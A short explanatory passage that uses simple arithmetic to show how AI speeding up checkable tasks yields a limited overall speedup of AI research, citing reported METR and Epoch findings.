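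AI with weak judgment could still speed up AI research a lot. If half of the work is checkable tasks and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole takes 0.5/10 + 0.5, or 55%, of the original time, a speedup of 1.8. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, slightly more than this. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do at least 90% of the work, even if it did its share instantly. The calculation ignores limits such as computing power, but it shows how AI could improve rapidly on METR's checkable tasks and still fail in the ways Epoch found. It also shows why claims of full automation depend on the tasks that are hardest to score.
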